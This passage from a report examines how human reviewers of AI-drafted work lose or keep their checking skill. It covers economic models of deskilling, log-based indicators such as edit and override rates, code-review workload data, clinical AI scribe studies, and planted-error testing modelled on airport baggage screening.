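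The evidence is consistent with these explanations but does not prove them. Fan points out that some researchers have randomised the kind of help people got, but none of them randomised how much of the thinking people did themselves.

### From one hour to a career

A gap of 15 or 17 points after an hour with a new library could grow over time if people who never learned the basics can't follow anything more advanced. It could also close once they use the library every week and have to fix what breaks. Shen and Tamkin's participants had less reason to learn Trio than if their jobs had depended on it.

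Nobody in the Trio experiment could ask a colleague for help, as a junior programmer in an office usually can, so the experiment did not compare AI help with human help. A colleague who fixes every bug for a junior may teach her no more than a chatbot does, and Shen and Tamkin list this as a question for later research. They also expect tools that automate more of the coding to reduce learning further, because those tools leave people even less to do. That is a reasonable guess, but their experiment tested only a chat assistant.

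Records from online platforms cover longer periods but lack random assignment. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice habits suggested heavier reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to teams for elite competitions. The study inferred AI use from those habits, but people who were losing interest might practice in the same way. Fan also describes data from a learning platform with 3.2 million interactions. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones, so a school that looked only at the unsupervised scores would have thought its students were improving.

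Most of the experiments gave people their own task and let them ask the AI for help, so the results apply less directly to entry-level staff assigned to review, who may never get a task of their own. Fan cites economic models in which automating entry-level work removes the way juniors pick up unwritten know-how, and early evidence that firms adopting AI hire fewer juniors. Neither the models nor the hiring evidence shows whether the juniors who are hired become good at judging drafts.

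People still learning the work may learn something from seeing so many drafts, as the customer-service agents apparently did. But those agents heard back from customers within minutes. A new doctor who approves an AI-drafted reply to a patient with a cough may never hear that the patient came back a month later, still coughing, and saw someone else.

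## Why a firm may let its reviewers' skills decline

A clinic loses time this week if it has a new doctor write some replies from scratch. If it doesn't, and she never learns to notice when a draft leaves out a drug, the harm may come years later and fall on a patient or her next employer. Several economic models from 2026 describe this trade-off. Their numbers come from assumptions, mostly chosen for illustration, so the models can show how a firm might end up with weak reviewers but not how often that happens.

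### More output now, less skill later

In Caosun and Aral's model, a manager chooses the share u of a worker's job that she does with AI. Her output is

(1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u

S is her skill, measured as what she would produce without AI. The first term is the work she does herself, and the rest is what she gets from the AI. α is the part of the AI's contribution that is the same for every user, and β is how much the contribution grows with her skill. γ reduces the value of each further use of AI, because she hands over the easiest tasks first.

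Under the equation given earlier, her skill moves towards (1 − u) × M at speed κ, where M is her full potential. The manager discounts future output at rate δ. At δ = 0.1, output a year from now counts for about 10% less than output today.

Take the case where β = 1, so AI gives a novice and an expert the same boost. Let γ = 1, κ = 0.3 a year, δ = 0.1, M = 1 and α = 1, and suppose the worker starts at her full potential. A little more AI use raises output now by α − 2γu per unit of use. It also costs κ × M in skill, and each unit of lost skill is worth 1/(δ + κ) in future output. The manager does best where the gain equals the cost:

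u = [α − κ × M/(δ + κ)] / (2γ) = (1 − 0.75)/2 = 0.125

So the worker uses AI for 12.5% of her job. Her output jumps from 1 to about 1.11, then falls as her skill declines towards 0.875. After about 6.9 years she produces less than she did before she had AI, and her output eventually settles at about 0.98.

In this example, a manager who foresees the skill loss would still choose to use AI. The discounted value of the worker's output is 10.16 with AI and 10 without, because almost seven years of higher output come before the small permanent loss. Warning managers about skill loss therefore won't necessarily change their decisions. A manager who gave every future year the same weight as the present one wouldn't use AI here.

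Slow forgetting makes a manager more willing to let skill decline, because the loss comes later. If κ were 0.1, the best share of AI use would double to 25%, and skill would settle at 0.75. If skill faded as fast as accuracy did in the movement-skill research described earlier, the best share would be under 4%.

### How the choice becomes a trap

Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" for cases where AI leaves a worker worse off over her whole career than if the firm had never adopted it. This can happen only if someone else decides how much AI she uses or if she overlooks some of its harms, because otherwise she could avoid the loss by not using AI.

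Suppose the manager expects to stay for three years, which Caosun and Aral represent with a discount rate of 0.33. In the same example, he sets AI use at 26%. Output starts at 1.19 and stays above 1 for about four and a half years, by which time he has left. The worker's skill ends up at 0.74 and her output at 0.93. At her own discount rate of 0.1, her career is worth 9.97, compared with 10 without AI.

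That is a loss of only 0.3%, so the trap does little harm here. The comparison also assumes that the worker's rewards rise and fall with her output, which is rarely true of someone on a salary. But her skill can also be worth something outside this job, for instance when she looks for another one. If a unit of skill is worth more to her elsewhere than about a sixth of what it adds to her output, she loses even when her manager has the same discount rate as she does.

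The model can also produce permanent skill gaps between colleagues. When AI helps unskilled workers most (β below 1), they use it more, lose skill and then need it more. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, a worker who starts below about a third of her potential ends up with no skill, while a colleague who starts just above that point reaches her full potential. A more impatient manager raises the cut-off, so a junior employee who would have reached her full potential can end up with no skill instead.

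The model's weak point for reviewers is its skill equation, which contains neither α nor β, so in the model an hour of careful review reduces skill as much as an hour of clicking "approve". Workers in the model also cannot learn from AI. Caosun and Aral give customer-service scripting as an example of work where skill would erode to nothing, yet the customer-service agents described earlier seem to have learned from their software.

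### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan model a firm whose staff look for errors with an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. The firm chooses how much skill to maintain, given that it pays for practice and training and bears the full cost of every error it misses. The table shows the results for three checkers, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, after a long period without a failure.

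| Automated checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These rates come from a simulation with made-up parameters, and nobody has observed them in a real firm. The firm with the best checker ends up with staff who do little better than people without the relevant training, who would catch 12.6% of errors. The firm starts rebuilding its staff's skill as soon as the checker fails, so most of the gap closes within ten periods, but the model doesn't define how long a period is.

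The firm lets its reviewers' skill decline because skill adds so little while the checker works. The model combines independent sources by adding the squares of their sensitivities (d′). Starting from untrained staff, one unit of skill raises detection from about 47% to 59% alongside the weakest checker. Alongside the strongest, it raises detection only from about 99.1% to 99.4%, so a manager who looks only at days when the checker works would see little reason to pay for training.

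If checkers are down 20% of the time, a firm with the strong checker still misses fewer errors over the long run than a firm with the weakest (8.8% compared with 15.0%). But during failures it misses more (41.3% compared with 23.0%). The model assumes that errors are no more common during a failure. If the same software update disables the checker and introduces new mistakes, the firm will have kept too little reviewing skill even by its own standards.

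A firm could have both the strongest checker and a usable reserve of skill. Gan and Gan calculate that always keeping enough skill to catch at least half of the errors without the checker would raise this firm's combined cost of errors, practice and training by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period. That is still far below the 1.203 that a firm with the intermediate checker pays. But a firm that minimises its average costs has no reason to keep the reserve unless a customer or regulator insists.

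Firms also often bear only part of the cost of their errors. With the intermediate checker, a firm that bears 30% of that cost keeps so little skill that its staff catch 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

### When failures become rare

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) report in *Managing the Human Fallback* that AI now generates about three quarters of new code at Google and engineers approve it. They model how much of the work a firm should route through a person when the AI does it better. They call this share engagement, and it includes hands-on work and deeper review. Engagement lowers output today because the person is worse at the job than the AI.

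In the model, workers learn partly by taking over when the AI fails. The engagement needed to keep a worker's skill steady is

E / (L × f + E)

where f is the AI's failure rate, L is the speed of learning and E is the speed of erosion. With the values from one of their examples (L = 0.5 and E = 0.3), the worker needs 57% engagement if the AI fails 45% of the time. She needs 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. As failures become rarer, they provide less practice, so the firm has to provide more of it deliberately.

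But if a firm's workers can't leave, their skill earns it money only when the AI fails, so the firm cuts their engagement as it expects fewer failures. The formula depends on the assumption that people learn from real failures. Giving staff realistic practice cases could make their learning depend less on those failures.

Training is a worse investment for a firm when workers can leave and take their skill with them, but workers may also choose an employer because it will teach them something. Singh and colleagues find that when workers care only slightly about learning, firms invest less in skill than they would if nobody could leave. If workers care a lot, firms may compete by offering practice, mainly to people who are already fairly skilled. Without that competition, the firm gives the most practice to its least skilled staff, because they cost the least to bring up to a useful level.

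Paying reviewers to stay alert also becomes more expensive as AI improves. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, describe a model by Bastani and Cachon in which a firm may prefer a less reliable tool for this reason. In the earlier insurance example, a check takes $3 worth of effort and finds 60% of errors. If the reviewer's only reward for checking were a bonus for each error she caught, the bonus would have to be at least $250 to cover her effort when 2% of letters are faulty, and at least $5,000 when 0.1% are.

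Aouad and colleagues' model assumes that people are short-sighted and put in just enough effort to reach an output that seems worth the trouble. Better AI lets them reach that output with less effort, so fewer of them become skilled enough to exceed it, and average output can fall in the long run. Output can also fall without any loss of skill if the AI gets better when it works but fails as often as before. People put in less effort because the AI usually helps, and when it doesn't, they have done too little themselves to make up for it.

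### Why reliance can be hard to reverse

A firm that plans to use AI while it's cheap may find it hard to go back to unaided work if the price rises. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) simulate people who tend to copy whichever way of working benefits their peers more. A fully skilled person's unaided work is worth 1. As the benefit of AI slowly rises, most people keep working without it until the benefit reaches about 0.925, and then adoption jumps. If the benefit then falls, most people keep using AI until it drops to about 0.325, because they have lost their skill and would gain very little from working alone.

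Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models when a population that relies on AI goes back to working without it. In the model, people go back when AI's benefit falls below a threshold, which depends on how fast they relearn, not on how fast they forget. In a version where people change only by copying others, the threshold is 0.32. It rises to 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast.

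A temporary discount can leave people relying on AI after it ends. Lambiotte models this by raising the benefit of AI from 0.6 to 1.2 for a while and then returning it to 0.6. If people decide about once a week whether to rely on AI, and their skills adapt over about five weeks, roughly 16 weeks of the higher benefit leave most of them relying on it permanently. Real professional skills probably fade more slowly, so a discount would have to last longer.

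These two models fit a firm of reviewers only loosely. They assume that AI-assisted work is equally good whoever does it, which leaves no role for a skilled reviewer, and they include nobody who can order or pay for retraining, as a manager can. In Lambiotte's simulations, though, groups with the same average skill and the same AI use can end up in opposite states, and skill helps a group return to unaided work much more when the people who have it still work without AI. This suggests that a manager may want to track the skill of the people who still write their own drafts, because it could be falling while the firm's average test score looks healthy.

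### The case for letting a skill lapse

Losing a skill is sometimes worthwhile. In Caosun and Aral's example, whether it is depends on α, the part of the AI's contribution that needs no expertise.

| α | Share of work done with AI | Skill in the long run | Output at first | Output in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 12.5% | 0.88 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| 1.25 | 25% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
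| 1.50 | 37.5% | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.05 |
| 2.75 | 100% | 0 | 2.75 | 1.75 |

In the last row, the worker has lost the skill completely, and output is still 75% higher than it was before AI. A firm that preserved the skill would be paying for something it no longer needed. Caosun and Aral put data entry and templated correspondence in this category. As AI improves, more jobs may move down the table.

The model also includes only one skill. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that a programmer who stops writing routine code may get better at designing systems or evaluating AI output, and could be better off as a result. A test of her routine coding would measure only the loss. But a reviewer's new skill may depend on the old one, as it does for the doctor who can't spot a missing drug because she wouldn't have thought of it herself.

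Rebuilding a lost skill may not be worthwhile either. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models a whole economy in which AI learns from data on what workers do, so people who rely on it too heavily also make it worse for everyone else. A planner who took this into account would cut average AI use from 73% to 40% of work, or from 88% to 39% if all new workers started with little skill. But the planner would still leave a group of low-skilled workers fully dependent on AI, because they couldn't rebuild their skill quickly enough within a career. The policy's long-run gains in these two cases are 7.2% and 11.8%, but they shrink to about 1.5% and 0.3% when Cai counts the output lost while people relearn.

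Even a firm that needs protection against failures may not need people to provide it. Gan and Gan point out that a second automated check, a safe delay, a pause in service or outside experts could leave the firm needing little or no human reserve. In their simulation, the firm with the strongest checker catches 21.5% of errors when that checker fails. Adding a backup as good as the weakest checker would raise this to about 53% without any extra practice, provided the backup kept working and its errors were independent. Without a backup, the firm's existing staff could catch 50.6% if it accepted false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%.

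The alternatives have limits. A backup built on the same model or reference material may fail when the original does. If many firms plan to hire experts in an emergency and none trains any, there may be nobody to hire. Retraining also takes time. If skill falls by 10% each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, a firm has to start with 37% more skill than it needs to still have enough until the training takes effect.

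Pausing work helps only if the firm knows that something has failed. A clinic can hold back routine replies when its software is down, but it has no reason to hold back a well-written reply that omits lisinopril. The case for letting a skill lapse is therefore much stronger when the skill is needed only during outages than when reviewers need it to find errors in ordinary drafts. A firm that lets its reviewers lose the skill of finding those errors also can't count human review as its safeguard.

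### Comparing the costs

Suppose an insurance company sends 1,000 letters a day, 2% of the drafts are faulty, and its automated checker is down for ten days a year. On those days, reviewers have to catch 200 faulty letters on their own. Suppose also, as in the model, that reviewers who have kept in practice catch 75% of them and those who haven't catch 21.5%, a difference of 107 letters. If each faulty letter that goes out costs $500, practice saves $53,500 a year. If practice costs $40,000 a year, it's worth paying for. If the checker were down for only one day a year, practice would save $5,350, and the company should drop it.

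Holding all letters until the checker is back could be cheaper still. With practice, the company pays $40,000 plus $25,000 for the 50 errors its reviewers miss. If it pauses, it pays only for the delay, which is cheaper if each day costs less than $6,500. This leaves out the few errors that the checker would miss anyway.

The calculation also leaves out whatever skilled reviewers add on the other days of the year, which could easily be the largest benefit. A firm would need more information to settle the question.

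| What to measure | When it favours keeping the skill |
|---|---|
| Errors that skilled reviewers catch while the software works | They catch many that less skilled reviewers miss |
| Unaided skill after months of reviewing | It falls, and regular practice prevents the fall |
| Time needed to rebuild the skill | It is longer than the firm can wait |
| Length and frequency of failures, including unnoticed ones | Failures are long, frequent or hard to notice |
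| Errors that a second automated check misses | They are mostly the same ones the first check misses |
| Cost of delay and of a missed error | Both are high |

A firm can get the length of known outages and the cost of delay from its records, but it has to test people to learn how much skill they have lost.

The answer also depends on who pays for the errors. If the insurance company pays only 30% of their cost, practice saves it $16,050 a year but costs it $40,000. It would cut practice and come out about $24,000 a year ahead, while its customers would lose $37,450.

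## What self-reports and work logs reveal about reviewers

Testing reviewers takes time and money, so a firm will usually start with information that is easier to get. It can ask reviewers how carefully they check and look at the software's records of their work.

### Asking the reviewers

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. This fits the idea that trust makes people check less. But the survey recorded how much thinking people believed they had done, not whether they caught any errors. The participants also chose their own examples, about three each, which may not reflect how people review when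 they have dozens of drafts to get through in an afternoon.

People can also be wrong about whether they are paying attention. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and several hadn't noticed that they'd stopped checking until something went wrong, such as the AI citing an article that didn't exist. In a follow-up experiment, 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite a hidden defect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. If a manager had asked whether they'd checked the code, many could have sincerely said yes.

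Estimates of time saved are unreliable too. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,691 people did small tasks such as adding two numbers or editing a sentence. People predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, a saving that could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, AI made people about ten seconds slower. Experience didn't correct the mistake. People assigned to use AI first were more inclined afterwards to think it was faster.

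One reason may be that people mistake less effort for less time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a similar experiment with 1,237 people, found that AI made tasks feel easier, by 0.61 points on a 7-point scale, but didn't shorten them overall. In both papers, though, one group made the predictions and another did the tasks, so the results don't show that workers misremember how long their own work took. Participants also spent much of the time writing prompts, which a reviewer who receives a finished draft doesn't have to do.

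Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) found a related gap among doctors who use AI scribes, which listen to a patient's visit and draft the note. Doctors widely saw the scribes as valuable, but the measured time savings were concentrated among those who had previously spent the most time on notes, according to UCSF's *Who We Are*. A survey is still the easiest way to learn why people skip checks, because a doctor can explain that she spent only the forty seconds shown in the log on a message because she had thirty more to answer before lunch.

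### What the software can count

Most of the other cheap indicators come from records that a firm already keeps.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | Another reason it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted unedited | Drafts approved without changes ÷ drafts approved | The drafts get better |
| Size of edits | Words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the draft | The software writes longer drafts |
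| Time per draft | Time of approval − time of opening | The reviewer takes a phone call |
| Override rate | AI recommendations rejected ÷ recommendations reviewed | The AI gets harder cases |
| Later corrections | Approved items that someone later fixes or withdraws ÷ items approved | People have less time to look for old errors |
| Complaints | Complaints about approved items ÷ items sent | Customers get an easier way to complain |

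Even the first indicator, the acceptance rate, depends heavily on what the firm counts. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) followed 1,868 physicians at an American health network as they started using Abridge, an AI scribe. The physicians left 80% to 90% of the AI's text unchanged. But this figure covers only the notes they kept, on average 29% of them, so a physician who throws away a bad note and writes her own doesn't lower the acceptance rate.

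At the New York health system mentioned earlier, 80% of messages went unanswered, so clinicians couldn't have used more than 20% of all drafts, even if they had used one for every reply they sent. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that the rate of use rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the software's instructions. Such an increase can happen without any change in how carefully people review.

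A low edit rate can mean that most drafts needed little correction. In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes (*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, reports that physicians signed nearly 15% of the notes without edits and treats this as a sign of fading vigilance. But he also reports that 94.7% of notes had no serious errors, so physicians could have left 15% unedited even if they had read every word. The error figure comes from only 356 notes that physicians evaluated, and it excludes any errors they missed.

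Averages can also hide the people a manager most needs to talk to. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final notes at the University of California, Irvine, and sorted 207 clinicians into three groups.

| Group | Clinicians | Note sections with no change |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy editors | 28 | 1.7% |
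| Moderate editors | 175 | 5.5% |
| Minimal editors | 4 | 100% |

The average share of unchanged sections is 6.8% when every clinician counts equally. Without the four minimal editors it would be 5.0%, so a manager who saw only the average would probably not notice them. But these four may not have been careless. Cho and colleagues counted everyday and clinical terms from a dictionary, so a clinician who corrected only a number could appear to have changed nothing.

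### Small edits, quick approvals and overrides

The size of an edit is a poor measure of its importance. *AI and the Clinical Note* (2026), a presentation by the UCSF rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany, describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. She and her doctor decided to stop it, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." UCSF's progress notes now average 5,961 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. Correcting this error would change one word, or 0.1% of such a note, while deleting a harmless paragraph about a holiday might change 10%. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* similarly objects that overall similarity scores don't show what content a clinician changed. A clinic could count changes to drugs, doses and diagnoses separately from changes in style.

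The Dartmouth researchers estimated how much physicians would have to change the AI's replies to patients, but they didn't watch anyone edit. In one case, a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug was worried about constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A physician reviewing such a draft might send it anyway, so a draft may get far fewer edits than it needs. The researchers also found that adapting the AI to each physician's writing style reduced the estimated editing by 26%. If a clinic did this, its edit rate would probably fall no matter how carefully its doctors checked the drafts.

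*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) scores drafts separately on themes such as showing empathy, asking about medication and telling patients what to do if they get worse. A clinic could also track its doctors' edits by theme. If doctors kept shortening greetings but stopped adding questions about medication, that would be more worrying than an overall fall in edits.

Time per draft is most useful when it's very short. At 250 words a minute, a 200-word reply takes 48 seconds to read, so a doctor who approves it after five seconds almost certainly hasn't read it all. A long time is much weaker evidence of careful review. The Atlassian participants spent longer on the polished proposal and noticed fewer of its flaws, and one of Dissanayake's interviewees watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes and similar tools, found that measures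 of editing burden were uncommon. In a simulation it describes, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note.

A low override rate can be good or bad. The recruiters in the hiring experiment described earlier would have been more accurate if they had overruled the better AI less often. A fall in overrides at a real firm could mean that reviewers are learning when the AI is right, or that they have stopped questioning it. The firm can't tell which unless it knows the right answers in at least some cases.

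### Code review as the workload doubled

The most detailed field evidence on workload comes from programmers. When programmers finish a change to a shared program, they submit it as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

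Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

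We can combine these figures to see roughly what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to produce.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the share with comments nearly halved. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. A manager who tracked only the amount of reviewing would have seen an increase and missed the sharp fall in coverage.

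A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. He et al. also found that pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Reviewers evidently still looked closely at some of them.

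Records from open-source projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, and comments per thousand lines fell for both. Part of the drop in comments could come from longer changes, since one good comment on 500 lines is a lower rate than one on 100.

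Review comments are also becoming harder to interpret. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), between 39% and 46% of developers used AI to generate review comments that a person then handled, so a comment posted under someone's name may show very little about how much that person read. A lack of comments is ambiguous too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, but warns that maintainers may have inspected them without recording it.

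Approvals given while a coding agent is still working raise the same difficulty. Dissanayake's interviewees described approving commands without examining them and asking for one fix after another without reading the code. A firm's log of such a session would show plenty of activity, even though the user hadn't read the code. Short prompts aren't a reliable warning sign either, because an expert who knows exactly what she wants may also write little. Because these were interviews about everyday use, they can't show how often people approve an agent's actions without reading them.

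### Waiting for errors to come back

The study by He and colleagues found no increase in faulty code that needed fixing later at the software company. We might expect such an increase if reviewers had become careless. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up.

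The caution is justified because the number of reversals depends on the volume of work. Reversals per developer grew by a factor of 1.4 while pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8, so the share of pull requests that were reversed fell by about a fifth. A reversal also requires someone to notice a fault and decide to undo the whole change, so the count leaves out security holes that nobody has found yet.

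He and colleagues also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that weren't merged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more of them, or developers may have abandoned more because AI makes it easy to start something and drop it. Neither explanation fits a company that approves everything, but a stable merge rate wouldn't have been evidence that reviewers were catching errors.

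Complaints are even slower to reveal a problem. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 AI-drafted replies a month, and the errors its doctors miss rise from 8 to 13 a month. If one missed error in 20 leads to a complaint, complaints will rise from about five a year to about eight, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Reviewers' own reports, by contrast, cover only the errors they notice. If a doctor starts reporting more errors, she may be checking more carefully, or the software may have got worse.

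### Auditing the drafts that people accepted

Suppose the share of replies that doctors at this clinic accept unedited rises from 60% in January to 80% in June. The drafts may have improved, the doctors may be checking less, or they may have stopped making edits that weren't worth the trouble.

The clinic can draw a random sample of unedited replies from each month and ask an experienced doctor to check them against the patients' records. The doctor shouldn't know which month a reply comes from, and should record serious errors separately from minor flaws such as clumsy wording. The table shows what the doctor would find per 1,000 replies sent if only one thing had changed.

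| What changed | Serious errors left in | Minor flaws left in |
|---|---|---|
| The drafts improved | Fewer | Fewer |
| Doctors check less | More | More |
| Doctors stopped making cosmetic edits | About the same | More |

The quality of the drafts and of the reviewing may change at the same time. Say the January drafts contained 20 serious errors per 1,000, of which doctors corrected 12 and missed 8. By June the software has improved and the drafts contain only 10, of which doctors correct 4 and miss 6. An auditor who checks only the final versions will see errors fall from 8 to 6, even though the share of errors that doctors catch has fallen from 60% to 40%.

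To detect this, the clinic also has to audit a sample of the edited replies, comparing each with its original draft and counting the errors that doctors fixed and those they missed. The auditor should check the final versions too, because some physicians in Biro's simulation edited a reply but left the serious error in it. *For the record* reports a similar comparison for notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

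The main drawback is the time auditing takes. Even if the auditor finds no serious errors in 300 unedited replies, the clinic can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, it would need to audit about 2,300 replies from each month. At three minutes each, a doctor would need 115 hours for each month audited. A small clinic could combine several months, or it could concentrate on riskier replies, such as those about new medication, though the results would then apply only to those replies. It could also plant known errors so that there are enough to count.

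### Watching the same people for longer

A single audit can't show whether a particular doctor is getting worse at reviewing. That requires following the same reviewers over time, and studies that do this for AI drafts are hard to find. The study by He and colleagues used 28 months of data, including 246 developers who were active throughout. The study by Aslim and colleagues used data from May 2024 to November 2025. Neither measured how many errors the same people caught over time.

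Aslim and colleagues found that physicians became more likely to keep the AI's notes over time. The share they kept was about 5 percentage points higher after two to five months than in the first month, and 12 points higher after six to twelve. The researchers call this "deepening reliance" and attribute it to physicians learning to work with the scribe, but better software or weaker checking could also explain it. The paper is inconsistent about the share of text physicians left unchanged, describing it as rising with experience in one place and stable in another.

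UCSF is trying to make long-term AI monitoring a routine part of its health system. UCSF's *First Continuous AI-monitoring Platform in Clinical Care* reports that its Impact Monitoring Platform for AI in Clinical Care (IMPACC) began with a $5 million gift. Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring there, lists seven areas the platform covers: automation bias, deskilling, utilisation, effects on workflow, staff experience, patient experience, and overall usefulness.

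The software can record most of the measures she presented. UCSF tracks how clinicians' editing changes over time in two sections of the note, the patient's history and the doctor's assessment and plan. It found that notes became about 5% longer after the scribes were introduced, which gives reviewers more to check. It is also building language models to identify safety-critical events in the feedback physicians send through the scribe's app. Her presentation includes no measure of deskilling, and UCSF provides its full list of measures only on request.

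UCSF's method for choosing its first measures may make deskilling harder to include. According to UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring*, a panel of clinicians, researchers and data specialists rated each proposed measure from 1 to 9, and only those scoring at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility went forward. Edit rates are easy to collect from existing records, but to measure deskilling, a hospital has to check how well its doctors work without the AI, which takes time out of a busy clinic. Yazdany still writes her own assessments and plans because for her "writing IS part of my process for critical thinking".

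## Testing attention with planted errors and second reviews

A clinic's records can't show how many errors a doctor missed, so the clinic could plant some errors in the AI drafts she reviews and count how many she finds. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way.

### How airports test baggage screeners

At many airports, the x-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the pictures of some passengers' bags. Airports call this threat image projection and typically use it on 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the screen immediately shows whether the system added an image. If it did, she examines the same bag again without the added image. If it didn't, staff inspect the bag further. The added images also make threats less rare, which should help screeners spot real ones because people miss a larger share of rare targets.

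In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than luck. That is good enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, a level that took between 159 and 324 images per screener to reach, depending on the half-year.

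The number rose as the average hit rate approached the maximum, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't distinguish good screeners from very good ones. The hit rate may have risen because the screeners improved or because they began to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but the data can't show which explanation is right.

Buser and colleagues then compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. The screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose score on projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding an item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Scores on projected images therefore help predict how well a screener finds real items. But screeners found a larger share of the projected threats than of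 the smuggled items, so a screener who scores 90% on projected images will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats.

One reason may be that some of the images look fake. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of one airport's images to be unrealistic. By 2000, the US Federal Aviation Administration had a plan to check whether projected threats were as realistic as actual ones (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000, *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*).

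It is less clear that projecting threats makes screeners better at finding real ones. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues with newly trained screeners. Threats were rare in the first three sets of bags and in the last set, but common in the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of the threats in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the last. They had also had more practice by then, which could explain part of the improvement. A guide from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports that short bursts of projected threats work as well as scattering them at random. But the guide also expresses doubt that the images look real enough yet to make screeners feel that threats are more common.

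### Planting errors in AI drafts

A clinic that wanted to do the same with AI drafts would start with errors that have harmed its patients or nearly did, such as omitted drug side effects, missed signs of an emergency and outdated advice. Typos are easier to plant, but a high score on typos is weak evidence of safety. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests replaying near misses as well as inventing failures. Before replaying a case from its own history, a firm should have someone with plenty of time work out the right answer. It can then compare that answer with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

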